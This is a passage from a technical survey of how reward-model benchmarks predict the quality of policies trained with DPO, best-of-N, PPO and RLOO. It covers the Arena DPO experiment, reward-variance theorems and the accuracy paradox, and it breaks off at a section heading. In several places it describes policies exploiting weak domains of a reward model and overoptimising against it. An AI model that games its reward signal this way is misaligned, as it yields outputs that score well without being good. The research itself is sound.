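All nine policies were trained on pairs from the same pool of answers. Frick and colleagues took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, after removing unsafe ones, and 500 each from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MATH, a collection of competition math problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each prompt, with varying amounts of randomness to make them more diverse. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers, and its top answer to each prompt was paired with the one at the randomly drawn rank.

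Suppose the draw for a prompt gives rank 6. One reward model may rank answer 11 first and answer 3 sixth, so its policy learns to prefer 11 to 3. Another may rank answer 4 first and answer 11 sixth, so its policy learns to prefer 4 to 11. If two reward models put the same answers first and sixth, they produce the same training pair, however much their scores differ.

The training was fairly light. DPO ran with $\beta = 0.1$ and 64 pairs per update, so one pass over the data took only 125 updates. This may be one reason the nine policies ended up close together.

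### What the voters preferred

The table gives the Arena scores and two of PPE's measures of the reward models, pairwise accuracy and rank agreement. Both measures are based on 16,038 earlier human votes between the answers of 20 language models. Pairwise accuracy here excludes tied votes. For rank agreement, Frick and colleagues ranked the 20 language models by each reward model's preferences and computed the Spearman correlation with the human ranking.

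| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval | Pairwise accuracy | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 1228 | 1218–1238 | | |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
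| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| None (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 1152 | 1143–1162 | | |

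A lead of $\Delta$ points on the usual Arena scale corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

The best and worst of the nine policies are 44 points apart, so the best would win about 56% of votes between them. This difference is small for a single conversation but large compared with the gap between model sizes, since the unaltered 70B model leads the unaltered 8B model by only 50 points. Training with Athene-RM-70B closed 38 of those 50 points.

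Four of the nine policies finished below the policy they started from, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Training with these four reward models therefore brought no measurable gain, though the votes don't show that it did harm. The order of these four is also mostly noise, because they are within four points of each other. The votes support a coarser grouping in which four reward models clearly improved the policy, four did not, and ArmoRM is somewhere in between. Adjusting the votes for length and formatting barely changes the order.

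Reward model size was a poor predictor of the results. The largest model came last, and InternLM2-7B beat the 20B version by 31 points, with intervals that don't overlap. That gap would have been hard to predict from PPE's own measures. The 7B model was one percentage point more accurate on human votes, but the 20B model was better on average at identifying correct answers.

Sharing an origin with the policy didn't help either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes the second version of Skywork's 8B reward model as built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy here. The Skywork 8B model in this experiment brought no gain, whereas InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, came third. Malik and colleagues attribute poor PPO results to a difference in origin. The two results could both hold if shared origin matters mainly when the policy keeps producing new answers during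 training, but neither experiment tests that.

### Which measures predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues show most of the correlations between PPE's many reward model measures and the Arena score only as coloured charts. The numbers below are Pearson correlations computed from their published scores for the nine reward models, and may differ somewhat from the charts.

| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with Arena score |
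|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on MATH answers | 0.75 |
| Pairwise accuracy on human votes | 0.71 |
| Pairwise accuracy on checked answers, mean of five tests | 0.60 |
| Agreement with human win rates between pairs of models | 0.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy on instruction-following answers | 0.16 |
| Rank agreement over 20 models | −0.05 |

Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on human preference pairs is the best predictor, and they report a headline correlation of 0.77. They also find that maths is the most predictive of the five tests with checkable answers. With nine reward models, the gap between the first two rows of the table is too small to justify preferring one to the other.

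The failure of rank agreement is more surprising. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.95, yet it had the lowest pairwise accuracy of the nine and the policy trained with it was near the bottom. A reward model can have high rank agreement despite low accuracy because each language model appears in about 1,600 of the votes, and mistakes that favour no particular language model largely cancel out over so many comparisons. In DPO, each mistake becomes a training pair that favours the worse response. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary for Chatbot Arena's readers, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be suited to choosing a reward model for training, and rank agreement to choosing an automatic judge for comparing whole models.

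Accuracy on human votes also fails to predict some policy results. A scorer that always favours the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of the votes, more than OffsetBias, Nemotron or Skywork's 27B model. Yet OffsetBias produced the fourth-best policy. It did much better on checked answers, where its mean accuracy of 64% was the second highest of the nine. Measures of correctness therefore seem to contain information that human votes lack, even if they predict less well than votes on average.

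One would also expect PPE's human votes to do well in this test, because the benchmark's votes came from Chatbot Arena, most of the training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 Arena votes, and Arena visitors judged the result. The design suits a developer who wants to please Arena users, but it gives weaker evidence of how well the same measure would predict results with other prompts or judges.

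### Worst categories predict better than averages

Frick and colleagues also asked how to combine a reward model's scores across six categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, maths, and pairs of similar answers. They rescaled the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that categories with more varied scores didn't count for more. Then, instead of averaging, they took a chosen quantile of each reward model's six scores, ranging from the score in its worst category (the lowest quantile) to the score in its best (the highest).

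For nearly every measure, the correlation with the Arena score rose as the quantile fell. The correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 near the lowest quantile. Recalculating it from the published category accuracies, rescaled over the nine reward models alone, gives 0.61 for the best category, 0.71 for the average and 0.76 for the worst. The correlation is again highest for the worst category, but the gain over a plain average is small for a sample of nine.

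Skywork's 8B reward model, for example, ranked third of the nine for overall accuracy on human votes, helped by third place on easy prompts. It ranked sixth on maths prompts, and its policy also finished sixth.

The paper's explanation is that the policy can exploit any weak domain of the reward model during training. This fits PPO naturally but the DPO recipe less well, because in DPO the policy can't search for high-scoring answers as it trains. Some exploitation does occur earlier, when the reward model is used to select the best of 16 answers and may select one it has overrated. But a simpler explanation may be enough. The training prompts cover many kinds of task, so a reward model that is bad at maths mislabels many of the maths pairs, and its accuracy on chat doesn't correct those labels.

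### The negative correlation with the first RewardBench

Frick and colleagues take the negative correlation with the first RewardBench as a sign that the benchmark stopped being informative as reward models improved. They limit this claim to top models, the only kind they used in their DPO experiment.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, give the RewardBench scores of four of the nine, which show how narrow the range was.

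| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE accuracy on human votes | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3 | 56.6 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 1172 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 61.0 | 1173 |

Among these four, accuracy on human votes falls as the RewardBench score rises. Three of the four had indistinguishable Arena scores. None of the four most successful reward models is in this group.

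RewardBench's content may explain part of the mismatch. One of its four sections tests safety, including whether the reward model favours refusals when they are appropriate, but the Arena prompts used for DPO had been filtered to remove unsafe ones. Other items pair correct code with a deliberately broken version, or use answers written to mislead. A reward model that does well on these items may not be good at ranking 16 ordinary answers from one language model.

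Overlap between training data and test items is another possible cause. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from the second version of its training data because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Frick and colleagues list the two Skywork models without a version number. If they tested the first versions, those models' high RewardBench scores may partly reflect the overlap. This would still not explain Nemotron's position.

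### What the recipe uses from a reward model

The DPO data depend only on which of the 16 answers a reward model ranks first and which it places at the drawn rank. The spacing between its scores therefore has no effect here, though it matters a good deal in PPO.

The recipe's DPO pairs are also labelled more accurately than the reward model's pairwise accuracy suggests. The size of the effect can be roughly estimated with the noise model used earlier for best-of-N, in which a score is true quality plus independent normal noise. Under that model, a reward model that orders 75% of random pairs correctly would label about 86% of the DPO pairs correctly, and one with 60% accuracy would reach about 66%. This is because the top-scoring of 16 answers is on average 1.9 standard deviations above one of the other 15, while the better-scoring of two random answers is only 1.1 above the other. Real reward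 models also have systematic faults, and picking the top of 16 answers makes some of those worse.

The reward model never scores the changed policy's answers, so there is also no feedback loop in which the policy learns to produce more of whatever scores well. Frick and colleagues suggest this may be why PPE's best-of-32 measures of overoptimisation predicted little. They think such measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation, but did not test this.

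### Does sampling 32 answers resemble PPO?

In describing the half of PPE with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues write that sampling 32 answers per prompt produces KL divergences very similar to those seen in PPO. There are several problems with inferring from this that best-of-32 and PPO require the same things of a reward model, and that PPE's best-of-32 scores are therefore evidence about PPO as well.

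The remark concerns the 32 answers in the benchmark, not the 16 answers in the DPO data, so it doesn't show that the Arena experiment is closer to PPO. It is also based not on a new PPO run but only on a citation of Gao and colleagues, who had advised against comparing the two methods by KL.

Even at equal KL, the two methods can change a policy in very different ways. Best-of-32 can't make any answer more than 32 times as likely as before, because each of the 32 draws has only its original chance of producing that answer. PPO has no such limit. Take some odd kind of answer that the starting policy gives once in a million times. Under best-of-32, it would appear at most 32 times in a million. Now imagine that PPO has trained the policy to give it one time in five and otherwise to answer as before. The KL divergence of this policy from the starting one is

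$$0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{10^{-6}} + 0.8\,\log\frac{0.8}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 2.26,$$

which is below the 2.50 that the standard formula gives for best-of-32. A reward model that overrates this kind of answer would pass a best-of-32 test almost every time and still ruin the PPO run. The example is extreme, but it shows why a similar KL does not establish that the benchmark tests what PPO would test.

### Later comparisons through DPO

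DPO has remained a common way to compare reward models, partly because some of them can only pick the better of two answers. *R3* (2025) gives this as its reason for using DPO in its main comparison. The recipes vary. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) labels DPO data with a system that combines a reward model with correctness checks. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares reward models with checklists written for each prompt. Zhou and colleagues use DPO to validate their own maths benchmark, and Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, choose among several reward models during training.

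| Study | Answers to label | How the pairs are formed | What matters in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 16 from the starting policy | Top answer against one of random rank | Order within a prompt |
| *Agentic Reward Modeling* | 8 from the starting policy, or 4 from various models | Highest against lowest | Order within a prompt |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* | 2 from the starting policy | Higher against lower, keeping the 40% of pairs furthest apart | Order and size of the gap |
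| Zhou and colleagues | 4 from the starting policy | Judged correct against judged incorrect | Which side of a fixed threshold |
| Wu and Lu | New answers at each step | Preferred against not preferred | Order, on a changing policy's answers |

"Reward-labelled DPO" therefore covers several different tests. A reward model whose scores are not comparable between prompts is not penalised in the first recipe, but it would do badly under a fixed threshold. In Wu and Lu's version, the policy does produce new answers for labelling, which restores part of PPO's feedback loop.

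*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* used two of Frick and colleagues' nine reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its results agree with theirs on one point, that a high rank on the first RewardBench does not guarantee a better policy. In July 2025, Skywork's 27B model was fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard and ArmoRM was 24th. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, training with either one lowered the policy's average from 77.3 to 76.0. On InFoBench, another test of instruction following, both raised the policy's score from 78.1, Skywork's model to 82.0 and ArmoRM to 83.5. Skywork's model produced strong gains on two tests of general chat, while ArmoRM's results on one of these were mixed. Arena voters in the earlier study had preferred the policy trained with ArmoRM, so the order of these two reward models depends on the test.

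Zhou and colleagues built a narrower benchmark, Libra Bench, which tests whether a reward model can tell correct from incorrect solutions to hard maths problems. They used seven reward models and general language models acting as judges to label DPO data for two policies, and report that higher accuracy on the benchmark consistently went with higher scores for the trained policies on AIME, a mathematics competition. Training on labels from the most accurate judge, their own, raised one policy's score on the 2025 competition from 39.2% to 43.3% and the other's from 30.7% to 35.4%.

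Two features of this experiment make a positive result easier to get. The accuracies ranged from about 55% to 82%, a much wider spread than among Frick and colleagues' nine reward models on human votes. The benchmark also contains problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which were also used to measure the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that a closely matched benchmark can predict DPO results, which is useful to someone training a maths model, but not that the prediction would hold for other problems.

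Wu and Lu's work gives some support for paying attention to weak domains. They note that the top reward model on RewardBench 2 scored lower than the second-placed one on factual questions. Their method selects a reward model for each pair of answers, partly from its past record on similar pairs, and they report that this produces better policies than any single reward model on chat and reasoning tests. This result fits the worst-category finding but doesn't test it directly.

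*Agentic Reward Modeling* reports a larger improvement when the labelled answers came from the policy itself than when they came from a mixture of other models. Frick and colleagues' recipe uses only the policy's own answers, so its results may not apply to developers who label an existing data set.

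## Why the most accurate reward model can be best for selection and poor for training

The size of the gaps between scores has no effect in best-of-N or in Frick and colleagues' DPO recipe, but it matters in policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, which raise or lower an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average. Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton University worked out the consequences in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using theorems about training speed and experiments on small language models.

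### Reward variance

The gaps that matter are those between answers the policy actually gives. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, the reward variance of a reward model $r$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\right] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\left[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\right],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on that prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy. The last expression is half the average squared gap between two such answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) accordingly treats low reward variance as a small expected squared margin.

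A reward model can have high accuracy and low reward variance, because it can order every pair correctly while leaving only tiny gaps between the scores. It can also order most pairs wrongly with large gaps. Variance also depends on the policy, since a large gap between two answers adds almost nothing if the policy hardly ever gives one of them. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so comparing the variance of different reward models makes sense only after putting their scores on a common scale.

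### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt. A is excellent but rare, B is common and decent, and C is common and useless. A "flat" reward model ranks the answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. A "steep" reward model wrongly ranks A below B but scores B far above C.

| Answer | Probability | True value | Flat score | Steep score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
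| A | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The flat model is better for best-of-16. A appears among the 16 answers about 28% of the time, and the flat model then selects it, however small A's lead in score. The steep model selects B whenever B is available, which is almost always. The selected answers have an average true value of 0.71 with the flat model and 0.60 with the steep one.

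For training, give each answer an adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, with $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. The gradient of the average score with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\left(r(y)-\bar r\right).$$

For A, B and C, this is 0.0003, 0.0023 and −0.0026 with the flat model, and 0, 0.196 and −0.196 with the steep one. A policy-gradient step of size 1 adds these numbers to the logits. That step raises the policy's average true value from 0.314 to 0.371 with the steep model and to 0.3147 with the flat one, so the steep model's gain is 78 times as large.

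With unlimited steps and no KL penalty, the flat model would produce the better policy, one that gives A every time, while the steep model would lead the policy to B. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$, the steep model does better. The earlier formula for the best policy gives a final true value of 0.60 for the steep model and 0.35 for the flat one, whose score gaps of 0.01 are too small to outweigh the penalty.

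In this example, though, training with the flat model is slower almost entirely because its scores are on a smaller scale. Multiplying them by 74 gives them the same variance as the steep model's scores, and the first training step then gains 0.053, compared with 0.057 for the steep model. The main question about the theory is whether low variance is a real fault in a reward model or just a matter of units.

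### The theorems and what they assume

Razin and colleagues measure training speed by $t_\gamma$, the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. They assume that scores lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows the exact gradient in vanishingly small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

Their basic theorem covers any policy that generates text token by token through a softmax, as language models do. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\mathcal S$ the set of training prompts, then

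$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal S}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\right)^{1/3}}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. The bound holds for the rise in both the true reward and the reward model's score, with or without a KL penalty. The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. Because a small gradient could still grow quickly, Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, so the weights can't move far in a short time.

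Because of the cube root, variance has to fall by a factor of 1,000 for the bound to grow tenfold. The constant also shrinks with the square of the answer length, so the bound is too loose to predict how long a real run will take. It does show that training is slow when a reward model has very low variance, however accurate the model is.

The next two theorems need a simpler kind of policy, in which every answer has its own logit, as in the example. In the first, Razin and colleagues compare a perfectly accurate reward model with a bad one. The accurate model scores the answers in the right order, but all between 0 and $1/T$, so its variance is at most $1/T^2$. The time needed grows in proportion to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The bad model gives the top score of 1 to a single good answer $y^\gamma$ and scores near zero to all the others, in the wrong order. It can correctly rank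 only the pairs that include $y^\gamma$, so with 1,000 possible answers its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Yet if the KL penalty is small, the time needed is at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y^\gamma)$, which is small when the starting policy gives that answer fairly often.

The full version of the theorem allows almost any pair of accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. The theorem therefore does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

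Razin and colleagues also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. For example, a maths problem might have a good algebraic solution and a good geometric one. One reward model gives +1 to the algebraic solution and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for the geometric solution. A policy that often writes algebraic solutions and almost never geometric ones learns quickly from the first reward model, which gives it varied scores, and hardly at all from the second, which gives it −1 nearly every time. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habit. Both policies start with the same average true reward in the proof, so the difference does not come from one being more competent.

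None of this applies to best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for any policy and any $N$ (Proposition 1 of the same paper). Such a model orders all answers correctly, so it always selects the best of the $N$ answers the policy produces, regardless of the size of the gaps between their rewards. The proposition covers only perfect accuracy, so it does not guarantee that a reward model with 75% accuracy selects better answers than one with 70%.

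### Experiments with a perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models in the Arena experiment, as the gold reward. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the policy, a small open language model called Pythia-2.8B, with RLOO. This policy-gradient method compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and in this experiment there was one other answer. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, and used 33,135 to train reward models and 8,284 to train the policy.

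Five of the reward models were trained on different mixes of pairs, all labelled by the gold reward. Between 0% and 100% of the pairs were the policy's own answers, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. For the sixth, Razin and colleagues multiplied the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the order of the answers to each prompt but removes nearly all variance in the scores on that half.

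| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

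The shrunken gold reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models even outdid the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and in some cases overoptimisation could lower the true reward. Accurate reward models also reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. A benchmark of other models' answers can be misleading. Of the five imperfect reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback answers had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers and the lowest on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues describe reward models of this kind as poor teachers that tend to cause overoptimisation.

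Reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, which was half a pass over the prompts. The paper's main text gives only this figure, but its appendix repeats the experiment in other set-ups. The table shows the correlation with the gain in true reward across the six reward models. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of answers.

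| Set-up | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, a different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Variance predicted the rise in the reward model's own score much better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. The theory implies this, since variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in a useful direction. The low or negative correlations for accuracy are partly due to the experimental design, because one of only six reward models combined perfect accuracy with artificially low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models.

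### Published reward models and six starting policies

A second experiment used six policies and four published reward models, chosen for their varied scores on the first RewardBench. RLOO training lasted one pass over the prompts. The table shows the rise in gold reward, averaged over three runs. Its first row gives each reward model's RewardBench score.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
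|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

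The best reward model varies with the policy, as the theorem allows, but the one with the top RewardBench score came first for four of the six policies, although its lead in the last row of the table is within the noise. The clearest exception is the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, for which RM-Tulu-V2-8B led by 0.04, about three times the spread between runs. When Razin and colleagues repeated that case with a different training algorithm, GRPO, the lead disappeared and all four reward models finished between 0.274 and 0.290.

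The paper's figures for these runs also show how well variance predicts the result when no one has manipulated it. Across the four reward models, the Pearson correlation between variance and the rise in gold reward ranges from −0.56 to 0.23, depending on the policy. The correlation for accuracy on the policy's own answers ranges from 0.28 to 0.93 and is higher than the one for variance for every policy. However, four reward models is a very small sample, and one of them has a large influence. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies and the largest rise in its own score, but it was also the least accurate on the policy's own answers and never produced the best policy. So among reward models in actual use, low accuracy may be a more common problem than low variance. Malik and colleagues, who cite the variance result, focus on lineage match, another property of the pairing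 between reward model and policy.

### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant greater than one increases their variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this did not change their results. They explain that when variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and rescaling amplifies the noise too. Another likely reason is that they trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels much of any uniform rescaling. The theorems assume plain gradient steps, where rescaling has its full effect.

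Low reward variance is harder to correct when it affects only some prompts. With the shrunken gold reward, half of the prompts contributed almost nothing to training, and multiplying the rewards for all prompts by the same number cannot fix that. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, which would largely undo the shrinkage, but Razin and colleagues did not report a GRPO run with this reward model.

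How Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale also affects the measurements. They divided each reward model's scores by the standard deviation of its scores on 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. Total variance is then 1, and the reward variance is roughly the share of it that lies between answers to the same prompt. For the gold reward, that share is about a quarter. The rest is variation between prompts, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary and RLOO ignores. A reward model can therefore show low variance in these experiments because its scores shift a lot from prompt to prompt, even if it separates the answers to each prompt well. When they scaled the rewards by the typical spread within a prompt instead, in a repeat with Pythia-1B, the correlation between their original measure of variance and the gain in true reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28.

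Others have tried to raise variance deliberately. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the scores of an existing reward model to speed up training with GRPO. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that are accurate but take only a few values, such as right or wrong. The noise increases variance but carries no information about which answer is better, so if it helps, the reason can't be that it separates good answers from bad ones. *ReDit* also describes training time as inversely proportional to variance, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

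*MMR1* (2025), a project on reasoning with images and text, includes a theorem that complements the Princeton bound. It shows that with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the expected improvement in reward is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. *MMR1* therefore favours prompts with varied rewards. The theorem covers only the reward used in training, so if the reward model is inaccurate, a higher reward may not mean better answers.

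### The accuracy paradox

Before these theorems appeared, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones, in all three tasks they tested. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. Within each task, the reward models were trained for different lengths of time, from 2 to 5,730 steps, and their accuracies ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

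The rewards that Chen and colleagues recorded only partly support variance as an explanation for their result, which Razin and colleagues cite as evidence that accuracy is not enough. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Chen and colleagues also measured variability over the course of training, which is different from the spread over a policy's answers to one prompt. Their PPO settings standardised the rewards, which removes much of the effect of scale.

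Chen and colleagues' result has simpler possible explanations. They evaluated the policies with three further reward models, whose accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. These were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, so they could hardly show that training on one of those had made the policy learn something wrong. The settings also list a single random seed, and the comparison picks the top result from many combinations of reward model and training length, so a reward model of middling accuracy could come first by luck. The study is a reasonable warning against assuming that more accuracy always helps, but it is weak evidence that the ideal accuracy is below the maximum.

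### Errors that slow training and errors that help

Variance measures how far apart the scores are, but not which answers they separate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 paper from the Princeton group, examines that second question, and the three-answer example illustrates its main result. If the true values are used as scores, the gradient is 0.140 for B's logit and only 0.014 for A's, because B is much more common. The policy therefore moves towards B and can stay there for a long time. The paper proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Wrongly giving B a low score is beneficial because it would avoid the delay. Errors about very improbable answers, or ones that leave a bad answer below the policy's average score, are usually harmless.

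The same thing can happen with rewards for partial success. The group trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints, and the policy already met one much more often than the other. When each constraint earned half a point, the policy could learn only the easier one, while a reward for meeting both led it to learn both. In some other cases with a similar imbalance, partial credit worked better.

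The theory suggests a modified accuracy measure that forgives harmless mistakes. A test item counts as passed if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\left\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar r\right\},$$

where $\bar r$ is again the policy's average score on the prompt. A wrongly ordered item thus passes as long as every worse answer scores below that average. The group tested the measure on four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained by RLOO with 13 reward models, and ArmoRM again supplied the gold reward. The modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Even so, all the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. These figures come from accuracy on the training prompts themselves, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains markedly less well.

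Some failures in training have little to do with speed. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which judge answers by writing text. The two had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

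## The same reward models under best-of-N and PPO in the Allen Institute experiments

Two papers from the Allen Institute for AI each evaluated one set of reward models on a benchmark, with best-of-16 and with PPO. The first, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one was trained on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a larger mixture of preference data. The policy was Tulu 2 13B, from the generation before Tulu 3.

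Increasing either the size or the training data of the 13B UltraFeedback reward model raised both the score on the first RewardBench and the best-of-16 result. However, the 13B reward model trained on the mixture scored highest on RewardBench, while the 70B reward models picked better answers in best-of-16.

The choice of reward model made much less difference under PPO. Scaling up the reward model raised math results by up to 5%, but Ivison and colleagues were surprised to find only marginal gains in the other categories, including coding, safety and instruction following. Better preference data helped more, raising instruction following and truthfulness results by up to 8%. They rank the reward model third among the four ingredients they varied, behind the preference data and the choice between PPO and DPO, and ahead of extra training prompts.

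Four reward models are too few for a useful correlation. Malik and colleagues ran a larger version of the comparison to validate RewardBench 2 and took their PPO penalty from the earlier paper. The two papers share several authors and much of their training method, so any agreement between them is not fully independent evidence.

### How RewardBench 2 is built

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, all but one of them (Ties) in the best-of-4 format.

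| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer the right choice | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models that must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A checking program |
| Math | 183 | A correct result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It declines where it should | GPT-4o with a written rubric |
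| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | The worse answers respond to a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | A manual check |

The Ties domain contains requests like "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on it if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. This is the only part of the benchmark where the size of the gaps counts.

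The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. A reward model can therefore gain several points overall from a domain that has little to do with a particular developer's use, which matters for the PPO results.

About 70% of the benchmark's prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against 20 common tests of language models and found no overlap, so shared questions can't explain a high correlation between the benchmark and those tests. By contrast, the half of PPE with checkable answers is built from existing tests such as MATH and IFEval.

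### A weak generator for best-of-16

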